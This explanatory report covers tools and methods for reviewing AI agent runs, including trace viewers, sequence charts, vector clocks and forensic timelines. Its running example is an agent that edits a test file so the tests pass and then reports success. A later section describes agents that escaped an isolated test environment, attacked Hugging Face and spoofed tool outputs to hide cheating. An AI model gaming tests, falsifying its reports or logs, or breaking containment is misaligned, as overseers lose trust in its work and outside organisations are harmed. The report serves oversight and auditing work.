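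The model is also useful for tracking cost. For the agent that wrote a machine-learning paper, a viewer could add up the tokens in each branch of the tree and show which sub-agents used the most. It would have to avoid counting tokens twice, because the conventions allow token counts on both a parent and its children.

### Run A as a waterfall

Under these conventions, a turn with a tool call would have two spans, one for the model call and one for the tool. The drawing below combines them so that it has one bar for each step of run A:

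```
                0         40        80        120       160 s
invoke_agent    ========================================
  1 read        =
  2 search      =
  3 read         =
  4 edit          =====
  5 test               ===============
  6 edit                              =
  7 test                               ===============
  8 report                                            ==
```

The two test runs fill 75% of the width, and the edit to the test file fills 3%. Nothing ran in parallel, so every step is on the critical path, and the longest bars correctly mark the steps a developer should work on to make the agent faster. Halving the time of both test runs would cut the total from 160 seconds to 100, while removing step 6 would save five seconds.

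The waterfall gives each step its own row, so the two short file reads no longer merge as they did in the timeline in bands, and the reader can see that all eight steps belong to the same agent. But bar length measures only the time from an operation's start to its end, including any waiting. If an agent asked for permission to run a command while the user was at lunch, that command could have the longest bar in the chart.

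The harmful action would be even harder to see if model calls and tool calls had separate spans. The median tool call in Zhu and colleagues' logs took 0.3 seconds. If the tool saved the changed test file in that time, its bar would be about two pixels wide on a 1,000-pixel chart. The rest of step 6 would be a model call, and a reader could not tell it from the model call for an honest repair by its length.

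The waterfall's indentation shows that the agent called steps 5 and 6 directly. Like the timeline, though, the waterfall doesn't show that the failure at step 5 led to the change at step 6.

### Why the wrong step has no error flag

Viewers often colour failed spans red, but the flag only marks operations that failed, so a bad step may not stand out. OpenTelemetry's *Recording errors* requires a span's status to remain unset if the operation ended without errors. OpenTracing's *Semantic Conventions*, an earlier standard, set the error tag to true only if the application considered the operation to have failed. At step 6, the agent asked the editing tool to save a file and the tool saved it, so the application has no reason to report a failure.

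The failed test at step 5 is more likely to turn red. OpenTelemetry's *Add common guidance on recording errors on spans and metrics* calls for an error status on a command's span when the command exits with a nonzero code, as test programs normally do when a test fails. The agent's tool span may or may not be marked as an error too, depending on the instrumentation, because the tool itself may have run the command and returned its output successfully.

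So the single red bar in run A could be the only accurate sign that the code was still broken. The tests passed after the agent changed the test file, so the second test run and the false report would both look successful. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises developers to pass the error status of a failed tool call up to the parent span. That would help a reader find run A in a list, but it would also flag every run in which an honest agent's first repair failed. If an agent tampered with the tests in its first edit, its trace would have no red bars.

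A span can show a forbidden step if the rule concerns which component called which. Google's ad review team used Dapper to find database requests that went to the main copy when a replica would have done the job with fewer resources. Google also used Dapper to check that programs handling sensitive data didn't communicate with unauthorised ones. A trace would similarly show that an agent had used a web-search tool the task prohibited. But the name of a permitted editing tool wouldn't show that the agent had used it to change the wrong file.

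For that, the reader needs the call's arguments, which may be missing. Dapper recorded the names of calls but none of their data, to protect privacy. OpenTelemetry similarly recommends leaving out prompts, outputs, tool arguments and results unless someone opts in, because they can be sensitive and expensive to store. With the default settings, step 6 could appear as a successful five-second use of the editing tool with no file name, and rearranging the bars would not reveal the tampering. Developers who can't keep this material in the trace can store it separately, where they can restrict access, and record a link to it.

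Judging whether an action was right requires a separate check. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a benchmark in which agents use simulated smartphone apps. People list the correct state-changing actions for each task in advance, such as sending a particular message. The verifier ignores actions that only read information and compares the rest with this list. It requires exact matches for details such as identifiers, uses a language model to judge flexible text, and checks timing and whether dependent actions happened in the right order.

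The verifier matched the labels on 98% of 450 hand-labelled runs, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone. The verifier's approach suits tasks whose correct actions someone can list beforehand, so it would be harder to apply to program repair. For example, an answer key that listed exactly one edit would reject run A, but it would also reject a run in which the agent made a legitimate second repair.

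OpenTelemetry has a standard place to store the result of such a check, with a score and an explanation, so a viewer could show a judgement beside each bar. OpenTelemetry doesn't supply the judgement, so a developer still has to choose a method and decide how far to trust it.

### Views in current products

Braintrust's *7 best LLM tracing tools for multi-agent AI systems (2026)* (2026) compares several of these products. It says that LangSmith, from the makers of the agent framework LangChain, has a timeline showing the order and duration of operations. The open-source tool Langfuse draws parent and child spans as a tree. Arize Phoenix, also open source, breaks down costs by trace and span, and groups traces into sessions. Braintrust sells a competing product and ranks it first, so its criticisms of the other tools deserve more caution than its descriptions of their features.

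AgentPrism combines several of these views in an open-source library that developers can build into their own products. Its designers, in Evil Martians' *Debug AI fast with this open source library to visualize agent traces*, explain that they chose four of the twelve components they had explored:

- a tree of the steps, which can fold repetitive sequences into a summary
- a timeline with green for success, red for errors and yellow for warnings
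- a panel with the input, output and cost of the selected step
- a sequence diagram that replays the run step by step

Evil Martians found that engineers most wanted to see the hierarchy, but they don't say how many engineers this covers or how they found out. Folding the tree would save space in a long run with many retries. In run A, it might also put both edits under one heading, and a reader would have to unfold them to see that the second was different. The timeline would presumably show the edit to the test file in green.

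The company also says that visual inspection cut four hours of reading logs to 30 seconds, a reduction of 99.8%. One user it quotes went from four hours to ten minutes, a reduction of 96%, and the same page lists an 80% reduction among the benefits. Evil Martians describe no study behind these figures, so readers can't tell which faults the engineers were looking for or how often they found the right cause.

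The claims are more believable for some faults than for others. The main example is an agent stuck in a loop, which is easy to notice because it appears as dozens of identical bars in a row. Braintrust gives a harder example, in which an agent gives a wrong answer because a search at step 7 returned the wrong documents. Braintrust says the trace provides the diagnosis, but the search may have finished without any error. The tree helps the developer reach step 7, and the developer then has to read the documents and recognise that they are wrong.

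### Viewers for reading transcripts

Some viewers give the text more room than the timing. OpenTelemetry's guide notes that many monitoring products show recorded messages as raw JSON, a data format full of brackets and quotation marks. The free viewer in its example, the Aspire Dashboard, can instead show them as a chat, with the prompts, responses, tool arguments and results in order. The edit to the test file then gets as much space as its text needs, however little time it took, though a long printout from the tests could still push it off the screen.

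People who evaluate models often work with transcripts in this form. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, includes a log viewer where they can open each attempt at a task and read its messages alongside its score. For run A, the reader would see a passing score and could check how the agent earned it if they chose to open that run out of the hundred.

Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, is meant for larger collections. It uses language models to summarise transcripts and to search them for behaviour that the user describes in words. A reviewer could ask for runs in which the agent changed the tests to make them pass, without knowing the file's name or how the agent changed it. The reviewer would have to think of asking about tests, and the search could still miss such a run. It could also return legitimate edits to tests, so the reviewer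 would still have to read the passages it found.

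## How are runs with several agents drawn?

A span tree shows which agent called which. That may be enough when an agent hands a task to a sub-agent and waits for the result. But some agents exchange messages throughout a run, and then the reader wants to know who sent what to whom, and when. Long before language models, engineers who designed telephone networks and software drew message sequence charts to show this.

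### One lane for each agent

A swimlane is a parallel band of a diagram reserved for one actor. In a message sequence chart, each lane is a vertical line, time runs down the page, and an arrow from one line to another stands for a message. Suppose two agents share the work of run A. A coder reads, searches, edits and reports, and a tester runs the tests:

```
       Coder                         Tester
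         |                              |
  1-4  read, search, read, edit         |
         |------ "please test" -------->|
         |                         5  tests fail
         |<----- "tests failed" --------|
  6    edit the test file               |
         |------ "please test" -------->|
         |                         7  tests pass
         |<----- "tests passed" --------|
  8    report success                   |
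```

Here an arrow connects step 5 with step 6, which the timeline and the waterfall left unconnected. The coder changed the test file right after it was told that the tests had failed. The chart has no time scale, so the five-second edit takes up as much room as a one-minute test run.

But nothing in the messages looks wrong. Both requests read "please test", with no description of what the coder had changed. A chart of only the messages would omit step 6.

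### When timestamps mislead

A program that draws such a chart has to put the events in some order, and the obvious choice is to sort them by timestamp. If two agents work at the same time, this can suggest a connection that doesn't exist. Suppose the coder and the tester each have their own copy of the code, and the tester is still checking version 1 when the coder starts on version 2:

| Time | Event | Vector clock |
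|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Coder sends version 1 | [1, 0] |
| 1 s | Tester receives version 1 | [1, 1] |
| 5 s | Coder changes the code, which makes version 2 | [2, 0] |
| 7 s | Tester runs the tests, which pass | [1, 2] |
| 9 s | Coder sends version 2 | [3, 0] |
| 10 s | Tester receives version 2 | [3, 3] |

Nobody has tested version 2, but a log sorted by time puts the code change just before the passing tests, so a reader could conclude that version 2 passed. The timestamps are accurate here, but if the two agents' clocks disagreed by three seconds, the log could show the change and the test run in reverse order.

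The happened-before relation, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined in 1978, uses only the order that the actors' own steps and messages establish. Event *a* happened before event *b* if one of these is true:

- The same actor did both, and *a* came earlier.
- *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is its receipt.
- A chain of such links leads from *a* to *b*.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, whatever their timestamps. The change at 5 seconds and the test run at 7 seconds are concurrent because no chain leads from one to the other.

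A program can record this relation with vector clocks, which appear in the last column of the table. Each agent keeps a list with one counter for every agent, here the coder's and then the tester's. Beschastnikh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Distributed System Executions*, give the rules:

1. Every counter starts at 0.
2. An agent adds 1 to its own counter at each event, and sending or receiving a message counts as an event.
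3. Each message carries the sender's list, and the receiver keeps the larger number in each position.

At 10 seconds, the tester's list is [1, 2] and the message carries [3, 0]. Taking the larger number in each position gives [3, 2]. The tester then adds 1 to its own counter for receiving the message, which makes [3, 3].

An event with list C happened before an event with list C′ if:

C[i] ≤ C′[i] for every i, and C[i] < C′[i] for at least one i

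Sending version 1, at [1, 0], therefore happened before the test run, at [1, 2]. The code change, at [2, 0], has a larger first counter than the test run but a smaller second one, so the two events are concurrent.

The relation shows only which events could have influenced another. The coder's search in run A happened before the final report, for example, but may not have affected it. The relation also misses any influence that isn't in the record of communication. If both agents worked in the same folder, the tester could pick up a half-finished change without receiving a message, so a program would also have to track reads and writes of shared files.

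### Drawing the relation from logs

Beschastnikh and colleagues built two tools for programs that run on several machines. XVector is a set of libraries that add a vector clock to each line of a program's log, and ShiViz draws the result. Each machine has a vertical line with a coloured box at the top, each event is a circle, and lines between the circles show the happened-before relation. The log's text appears beside the drawing, and each entry is level with its circle. ShiViz may reorder the entries to keep them level, but only into an order in which the events could have occurred.

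ShiViz users can also draw a small pattern and search for it, such as a request that gets no reply within three events. When they compare two executions, ShiViz draws diamonds for any machines or events missing from the first. The comparison uses the events' text, so it would probably work poorly for agents, which can phrase the same message differently each time.

In a controlled experiment, 39 undergraduate and graduate students answered questions about a system by studying records of its executions. Those who used ShiViz answered significantly more questions correctly than those who didn't, with a very large effect. Another 70 students used ShiViz for two course assignments, and two researchers used it on complex systems they were developing. These participants' comments suggest that it helped them solve problems faster than other tools would have, but this was not measured.

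The experiment is good evidence that lanes and arrows help people understand how a distributed system behaves, but weaker evidence that they would help with run A, where the fault lies in what one agent did between two messages. By default, ShiViz merges neighbouring events that involve no communication into one larger circle with a number on it. Steps 1 to 4 of run A would become a circle marked 4. If the coder had opened the test file before changing it, ShiViz would merge both actions into a circle marked 2, and a reader would have to expand it to find the tampering.

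### Curves through a simulated town

*AgentLens* (2024) presents a tool for simulations in which many language-model agents live together, such as the small town in the program Reverie. (Salesforce's AgentLens is a different tool.) Each agent has a coloured curve instead of a straight lane. Time runs from left to right, and the curve's height shows where the agent is. When agents interact, their curves move closer together and the tool shades the area between them. A reader can also search for a word, such as "party", to highlight the points at which an agent had a memory about it.

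To label the curves, a language model first writes a short description of what the agent is doing at each moment, and the program turns each description into an embedding. It then slides two neighbouring windows along the sequence and calculates:

d = c(both windows together) − c(left window) − c(right window)

Here c measures how much the descriptions in a stretch differ from each other. If the agent does one thing in the left window and something else in the right, the combined stretch is much more varied than either half. This makes d high, and the program divides the timeline where d peaks. In one example, it reduces a writer's morning from 4,000 time points to five segments, one of them called "dedicated writing". Zooming in divides a segment further.

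This method treats brief changes as parts of a longer activity. That is sensible for a day in a simulated town, but in run A it could hide the five-second edit to the test file in a segment called "fixing the function".

AgentLens also links an agent's action to earlier events that may have caused it. It uses links recorded in the log where they exist, such as which memory the agent retrieved. Otherwise, it links the action to any earlier event with sufficiently similar text. These text-based links are only a guess, because two agents can write similar sentences without influencing each other, and a failed test may share few words with the edit it led to.

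In one example, a character called Isabella is planning a Valentine's Day party, and Sam learns about it without talking to anyone. The display shows that he was in the room while Isabella discussed it with someone else, so he had overheard them. A chart of conversations would not show this cause.

In the user study, 14 people from a university, mostly students, used AgentLens and a baseline. The baseline replayed the simulation on a map and showed the agents' records as text. On six short tasks, participants were significantly more accurate with AgentLens and significantly faster (p = 0.0012 for each):

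| Subject of the two tasks | Time saved with AgentLens |
|---|---|
| One agent's character and behaviour | 33% and 50% |
| Interactions between agents | 78% and 53% |
| Causes of behaviour | 39% and 72% |

In the harder of the two tasks about causes, over 42% of participants failed with the baseline.

Three longer tasks were about patterns in the whole town, and evaluators judged the answers. With AgentLens, nine participants traced how a topic had spread, and nine explained why a group of agents had gathered. Nearly everyone considered tracing the topic impossible with the baseline.

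The remaining task is the most relevant to reviewing an agent's run, because participants had to find unexpected behaviour without being told what to look for. Participants using the baseline found everything the agents did logical. With AgentLens, one participant noticed that an agent had stayed in his room all day, and another noticed that an agent could observe someone in the next room through the wall. These examples are encouraging, but an agent staying in one place is easy to see on a display whose curves show location, and tampering with a file might not be visible there at all.

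Participants also rated AgentLens favourably. On a five-point scale, they gave the curves 4.71 for helping them understand interactions. Tracing causes scored 4.00, the lowest of the eight items. On the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, AgentLens scored 67.5 out of 100, which is about average for software.

### Changing a message and running it again

When a chart suggests that one message sent a run off course, developers can use AGDebugger to test whether the run would have gone better without that message, which the chart can't show. Epperson, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe the tool in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*. They designed it after interviewing five developers at Microsoft, who were saving the agents' messages to a text file and reading them afterwards. A single task could produce 50 to 100 messages or more.

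AGDebugger lists the messages in full and draws an overview in which each message is a small rectangle, with the newest at the bottom. All the agents share one column, which works because a central queue puts their messages in a single order. The colour of the rectangles can show the sender, recipient or message type, but only one at a time.

The program saves every agent's state before it processes each message. If a developer edits an earlier message, the program restores the agents to that point and lets them continue from the edited message. The new attempt gets its own column, with the messages from before the change faded. The columns therefore represent versions of a run, unlike those in a message sequence chart, which represent agents.

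With run A, a developer could go back to "tests failed", add "don't change the tests" and see whether the coder repaired the function. Because the model's responses can vary, one good result might be luck, so the developer would need to repeat the experiment. AGDebugger also restores the earlier state only approximately. For a web-browsing agent, it saves the page's address and scroll position but not everything in the browser's memory. Going back also doesn't unsend any email an agent has sent.

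Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger on two runs in which Magentic-One had incorrectly answered a question from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The runs had 71 and 90 messages, and their raw logs had about 6,400 and 7,200 words.

In the first part, six people from Microsoft had 15 minutes to look for errors in each of the two runs. They used AGDebugger for one run and a reduced version, without the overview or the ability to go back, for the other. They described the errors equally well with both versions. With AGDebugger, they spent about 10 of the 15 minutes reading before they edited anything. Five of the six still preferred AGDebugger.

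In the second part, eight other people received a list of those errors and had 30 minutes to steer one run to the right answer. Two succeeded, both by editing messages near the beginning. Participants made 24 edits, 14 of which made an instruction more specific. Later edits sometimes had no obvious effect, possibly because older messages still in the context influenced the model more. This part had no baseline, so the two successes don't show whether AGDebugger helped.

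Participants in the second part nevertheless rated the ability to go back at 4.9 out of 5 and the overview at 4.1. They wanted this kind of control and said it helped them understand the agents. But the only comparison with a simpler tool found no improvement in how well people described the errors.

### Grouping messages by purpose

AGDebugger's users spent most of their time reading. Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DiLLS*, try to reduce the reading by organising a run around its goals. They use three levels from activity theory, a framework for describing human behaviour:

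- The **activity** is everything the agents do to answer the user's request, including any changes of plan.
- An **action** is one step of a plan, such as reading a document.
- An **operation** is a single thing an agent does for that step, such as opening a web page.

DiLLS opens with a table that has a row for each action. The columns show whether the agents completed the action, failed at it or never started it. They also show which agents worked on it and when they made progress. A warning icon between two plans marks the point where the earlier plan got stuck. From the table, a developer can open a list of the operations in an action and then the original log of each operation.

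Ordinary logs lack some of this information, so DiLLS prompts the agents to assess their own progress. Relying on self-assessment is a weakness for a run like A, where the table could show "fix the function" as completed because the coder would report it that way. But a self-assessment can also help the reader find a problem if they check it. One participant saw that the agents had claimed progress under a new plan, although they had only found the same web address as before. She opened the log and concluded that they had ignored what they learned under the earlier plan.

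In the study, 12 people who had developed multi-agent systems each examined two failed Magentic-One runs on GAIA questions. They used DiLLS for one run and a version with a chronological log for the other, and had 20 minutes for each.

| Measure | Chronological log | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Share of failures that all three people on a case reported | 20% | 58% |
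| Confidence in the findings, self-rated out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |

The differences in reported failures and in confidence were statistically significant. DiLLS helped participants most in recognising impractical plans and skipped actions, which are hard to spot without an overview. Participants also rated their workload lower with DiLLS.

The study had no answer key, so these numbers don't show how many of the reported failures were real. Sheng and colleagues did ask participants to point to evidence for each failure, and the higher agreement is somewhat reassuring because people who misread a log would probably misread it in different ways. But everyone using DiLLS saw the same labels and summaries, which could have led them to the same wrong conclusions, and their greater confidence would then be a disadvantage.

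DiLLS also depends on an orchestrator that makes the plans. Sheng and colleagues expect activities and actions to be harder to identify in systems where agents plan as they go.

### A flowchart that follows the log

*XAgen* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is designed to also suit people with less technical experience, such as designers and analysts who help build agent workflows. It draws a workflow as a flowchart with a box for each agent, task and tool. As new entries appear in the log, the matching boxes light up one after another, and users can replay the run later. They can open a box to see its instructions, tool calls and output, leave feedback, or change the instructions and run the workflow again. A language model scores the output of each task, and a ring on the box shows the average score over past runs.

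The flowchart stays the same size however many times an agent acts, but a still image doesn't show the order of repeated visits. This matters little in the current version, which is designed for linear workflows. But in run A the coder and the tester take turns, so a reader would have to watch the replay to see that the coder made a second edit after the failure.

Eight people from the researchers' organisation, half of them with extensive experience of developing AI systems, tried XAgen. They were asked to improve two workflows that the researchers had deliberately set up badly, one that redesigned a web page and one that wrote the related-work section of an academic paper. The baseline was raw logs plus AgentOps, a commercial monitoring dashboard. Each session lasted 20 minutes.

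All the results are participants' ratings, which were higher for XAgen than for the baseline on understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. Participants liked the flowchart best of XAgen's features. Wang and colleagues conclude that XAgen helped people locate failures, but they did not measure how quickly participants found an error or whether their corrections worked. They plan to measure both in future.

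### When there are too many lanes

One practitioner told Wang and colleagues that checking separate terminals for errors works with about four servers but wouldn't work with 50 agents. Giving each agent its own lane has a similar limit. One agent that wrote a machine-learning paper launched 79 sub-agents, so a chart of its run would need 80 lanes. On a screen 1,000 pixels wide, each lane would get 12.5 pixels, which is too narrow for a label.

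The arrows also get longer. If any agent could write to any other, the average arrow would end 27 lanes away and cross the 26 lanes in between. If every message went to or from the main agent, putting it in the middle would cut the average distance from 40 lanes to about 20, which is still a lot to follow by eye. The curves in AgentLens have the same problem. Its developers tried to keep them from crossing, but found this difficult as the number of agents and the length of the simulation grew.

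One remedy is to put all the sub-agents in a single lane, but this hides the messages between them and makes it harder to see which one did what. Readers also expect the events in one lane to have a fixed order, but sub-agents in a merged lane may have worked concurrently. If the coder and the tester shared a lane, the change to version 2 would appear just above the passing tests, as it did in the sorted log, and the reader could make the same mistake.

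Filtering removes some lanes and keeps the rest separate. When a ShiViz user hides a machine, a dashed line connects events that are linked through it, but the reader can't see what happened to the message on the way. ShiViz can also filter by one machine, which keeps only the machines that communicated with it directly. Suppose a manager agent tells the coder to make the tests pass by any means, and the coder changes the test file. A reader who filters by the tester would see the coder but not the manager whose instruction led to the tampering.

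A viewer could avoid this by filtering by the happened-before relation. The reader would choose a suspicious step, and the viewer would keep only the events that could have influenced it, including the manager's instruction. This would work best when agents mostly work independently. If they all report to one orchestrator after every step, almost everything earlier in the run could have influenced the chosen step, and the filter would remove very little.

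## How do investigators build one timeline from many logs?

Vector clocks only help if someone built them into the programs before the run. Break-in investigators usually arrive afterwards and have to work with whatever timestamps the machines kept. They merge these timestamps, which come from many kinds of logs and files, into a single chronological list called a super-timeline.

Early tools read only the timestamps that a computer stores for each file. SANS's *Digital forensic sifting super timeline creation using log2timeline* credits Kristinn Gudjonsson's program log2timeline with a resurgence of timeline analysis. Log2timeline now runs on Plaso, an engine that automatically combines file timestamps with other records into "super-timelines". Portland State University's course notes, *Plaso*, list event logs and browser history among these records, and Forensics Wiki's *Plaso* also mentions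 records from network equipment.

### Merging the records of run A

Suppose run A started at 10:00:00 UTC and left three records. The agent's trace uses local time, which is two hours ahead of UTC. The file timestamps on the agent's machine are in UTC. The test log comes from a separate server whose clock was 40 seconds slow.

Plaso's log2timeline tool would go through a copy of the disk, extract a timestamped event from each record it recognised, and store the events in a common format. Developers can add parsers to Plaso and would probably need to write one for the agent's trace.

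The investigator then has to convert all the times to one clock. For the trace, that means subtracting two hours. The server's error is harder to spot because each entry in its log looks normal, but comparing events found in two records reveals it. The first test run started at 10:00:27 in the trace and at 09:59:47 in the server's log, so the investigator adds 40 seconds to all the server's times. The second test run gives the same difference. If it didn't, the server's clock would have been drifting, and a single correction would be wrong.

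Without the correction, the second test run would seem to last from 10:00:52 to 10:01:52, and the test file would seem to have changed in the middle of it.

Plaso's sorting tool, psort, puts the events in order and by default drops duplicates. This is useful if the same log entry turned up twice, for instance in a log and its backup. But the trace and the disk both recorded the edit to the test file, and the investigator should keep both records because one can confirm the other. Without the trace's entries for the first seven steps, the merged list looks like this:

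| UTC | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:27 | Disk | File with the faulty function last modified |
| 10:00:27 | Test server | Tests start |
| 10:01:27 | Test server | Tests fail |
| 10:01:32 | Disk | Test file last modified |
| 10:01:32 | Test server | Tests start |
| 10:02:32 | Test server | Tests pass |
| 10:02:40 | Agent's trace | Run ends with a report of success |

In run A, this list shows that the file with the faulty function last changed before the tests failed. Unless the agent changed some other code later, a repair can't explain why they then passed. An honest second repair would have changed that file at 10:01:32, and an agent that tampered with the tests in its first edit wouldn't have changed it at all.

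A trace viewer shows only what the agent's own program recorded. In this case, the evidence against the agent comes from the disk and the test server, so the investigator can compare the agent's report with records the agent didn't write.

### Working outwards from a known event

A real disk can yield millions of events, so investigators often start from an event they already know about. Psort can limit its output to events near a chosen time, by default within five minutes on either side. For run A, that window around the failed test would cover the whole run.

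Timesketch is a web application that lets several people work on the same timeline. In the workflow described in *building-super-timelines-with-plaso*, an unsigned guide from Anthropic-Cybersecurity-Skills, investigators filter the timeline to a suspicious period or one type of record, then tag events and add comments for their colleagues. They can also save searches and run automatic analysers. They build their account of what happened from events that different sources support.

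A narrow window can leave out the cause. In the case described below, agents first left each other messages two months before the break-in.

The experiments with LifeLines and ShiViz give some support for showing related events together, which is much of an investigator's work. However, a super-timeline is usually a long table without the bars of LifeLines or the connecting lines of ShiViz. Participants in both studies could also assume the records were accurate, so the results don't show whether a timeline helps people decide which records to believe.

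### Four times for one file

Many file systems store four times for each file, which investigators abbreviate as MACB:

- **Modified:** when the contents last changed
- **Accessed:** when a program last read the file, although many systems update this only occasionally
- **Changed:** when the file's metadata, such as its permissions, last changed
- **Born:** when the file was created on that disk

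Each field holds only the latest time. If the agent in run A had restored the original test file after the tests passed, the modified time would show the restoration, and the earlier tampering would be missing from the list. Ordinary actions can also produce timestamps that look contradictory. On Windows, copying a file usually gives the copy a new creation time but keeps the old modified time, so the copy seems to have been modified before it was created.

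An agent that can run commands can also set a file's modified time to any date. On Linux, doing so updates the file's changed time to the present, so a mismatch between the two times is a clue that the modified time was altered. For Windows, the Timesketch guide similarly recommends comparing a file's times with a separate journal of file changes. It also suggests looking for gaps in the logs and for the entry that Windows writes when someone clears its security log.

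Even accurate file times don't identify who made a change. Some system logs record which process wrote which file, and investigators can use those logs to draw a dependency graph.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks in an environment it intended to isolate from the internet. About 1,200 agents found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August. At the same time, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR had sent three people, one of them from Redwood Research, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

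These reviewers combined two records. The first was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. The second was a copy of the agents' main message board, which the agents had improvised in a store of software packages by creating folders and using the messages as folder names. The copy contained about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million had names that began with the letters the agents used to mark messages. Most of these were fragments of longer files. After grouping them, the reviewers had over 70,000 messages and files.

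The reviewers could follow an idea from one agent to another by finding the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read a message. The links between these transcripts are close to the happened-before relation, except that the reviewers had to reconstruct them afterwards.

Hugging Face made its own reconstruction of the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts that add up to 17,613 actions over five days, grouped into 6,280 clusters. The busiest day, 11 July, had 7,677 actions.

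### Choosing which transcripts to read

OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. To find out how much these left out, the reviewers took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

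For the reviewers' third visit, OpenAI searched for transcripts containing both the board's location and the letters that marked a message. The search found 1,196 transcripts, some of which the reviewers already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the reviewers traced 93 to the exact action and six more to an agent. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts contained only a little over 90% of that activity, because many had gaps or ended early.

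The check was valuable because it used one record to measure what was missing from another, but it couldn't reveal agents that never posted on the board. METR found that some agents had also communicated elsewhere, but believes those messages were a small minority of the relevant ones.

The three reviewers couldn't read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol go through the full set twelve times, looking for a different behaviour each time and rating each relevant entry from 1 to 5. Other AI agents examined the results and wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. The reviewers spot-checked this work and read selected passages themselves. They estimate they used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

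METR regards this reliance on AI as a serious limitation. One analysis agent left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents involved, and the reviewers couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They still say the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

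### Estimating missing times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. The reviewers therefore looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that printed the date. They estimated the times in between by assuming that every entry took equally long:

t = t₀ + (k/n)(t₁ − t₀)

Here t₀ and t₁ are two known times, n is the number of steps from one to the other, and k is the number of steps from t₀ to the action in question.

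To test the method, they hid known times and estimated them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where the method works well.

Run A shows how such errors can mislead. Suppose we know only that step 1 started at 0 seconds and step 8 at 152. The formula puts the start of step 6 at about 109 seconds, but it really started at 87. The disk shows that the test file changed at 92 seconds, which would seem to be before the agent began to edit it, so an investigator might suspect that somebody else changed the file.

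METR faced a similar puzzle when one agent seemed to have tampered with its transcript before the message board existed. The reviewers now think the recorded time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the event wasn't tampering.

### When agents alter their own records

Many agents wanted to hide cheating from an automated grader that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, the agent secretly replaced the command or output in tool calls. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind but couldn't rule out subtler ones.

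OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false outputs in METR's transcripts, though OpenAI and METR may differ on what counts as an affected log. METR found no agent that had succeeded in rewriting earlier entries, and a log that accurately records a false output is arguably intact, but it would still mislead a reader. If the agent in run A had faked a passing result, its trace would show success, and the investigator would need the test server's own log to find the failure.

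Other gaps came from environment resets rather than concealment. A reset could erase recent parts of an agent's transcript, while messages on the board survived. One agent later found messages of its own that it didn't remember sending.

The agents could also have altered the board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access to the software store. METR saw no successful deletions and thinks major changes are unlikely, but can't rule them out.

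### Matching two companies' records

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone else's account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. These matches are stronger evidence than close timing alone, because unrelated activity is unlikely to share all three details.

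The reviews by OpenAI and METR mostly agree on when the main steps happened. OpenAI dates the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials to 09:41 UTC on 10 July, and METR dates it to around 09:40. But METR got its transcripts and board data from OpenAI, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than a match with Hugging Face's records. Those records were not wholly independent either, because Hugging Face rebuilt its technical timeline from the agents' logs on an outside sandbox (an isolated environment for running code). *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes that timeline.

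One difference between the two companies' timelines remains unresolved. According to Dubach, Hugging Face puts the first command with full administrator rights on an outside sandbox at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's table lists agents first running code on a cloud company's sandbox at 08:30, and the first confirmed full administrator rights there at 11:34. One of the companies may have missed some activity, or the entries may refer to different machines. Adjusting the clocks wouldn't show which explanation is right, but a machine identifier in both sets of logs could.

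## How can a diagram show what a run changed?

The super-timeline of run A shows when the test file changed, but the reader has to infer that the passing tests used the changed version. A provenance graph shows that connection by linking each file or result to the steps and inputs that produced it, so a reader can start from the agent's report and work backwards.

### Entities, activities and agents

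W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, provides a common vocabulary for such graphs:

| Term | Meaning | Example from run A |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A thing with some fixed aspects | One version of the test file |
| Activity | Something that happens over time and uses or produces entities | The edit at step 6 |
| Agent | Someone or something with responsibility for an activity or entity | The coding agent, or its user |
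| Used | An activity began to use an entity | Step 7 used version 2 of the test file |
| Was generated by | An activity finished producing a new entity | Version 2 was generated by step 6 |
| Was derived from | An entity is based on an earlier one | Version 2 was derived from version 1 |

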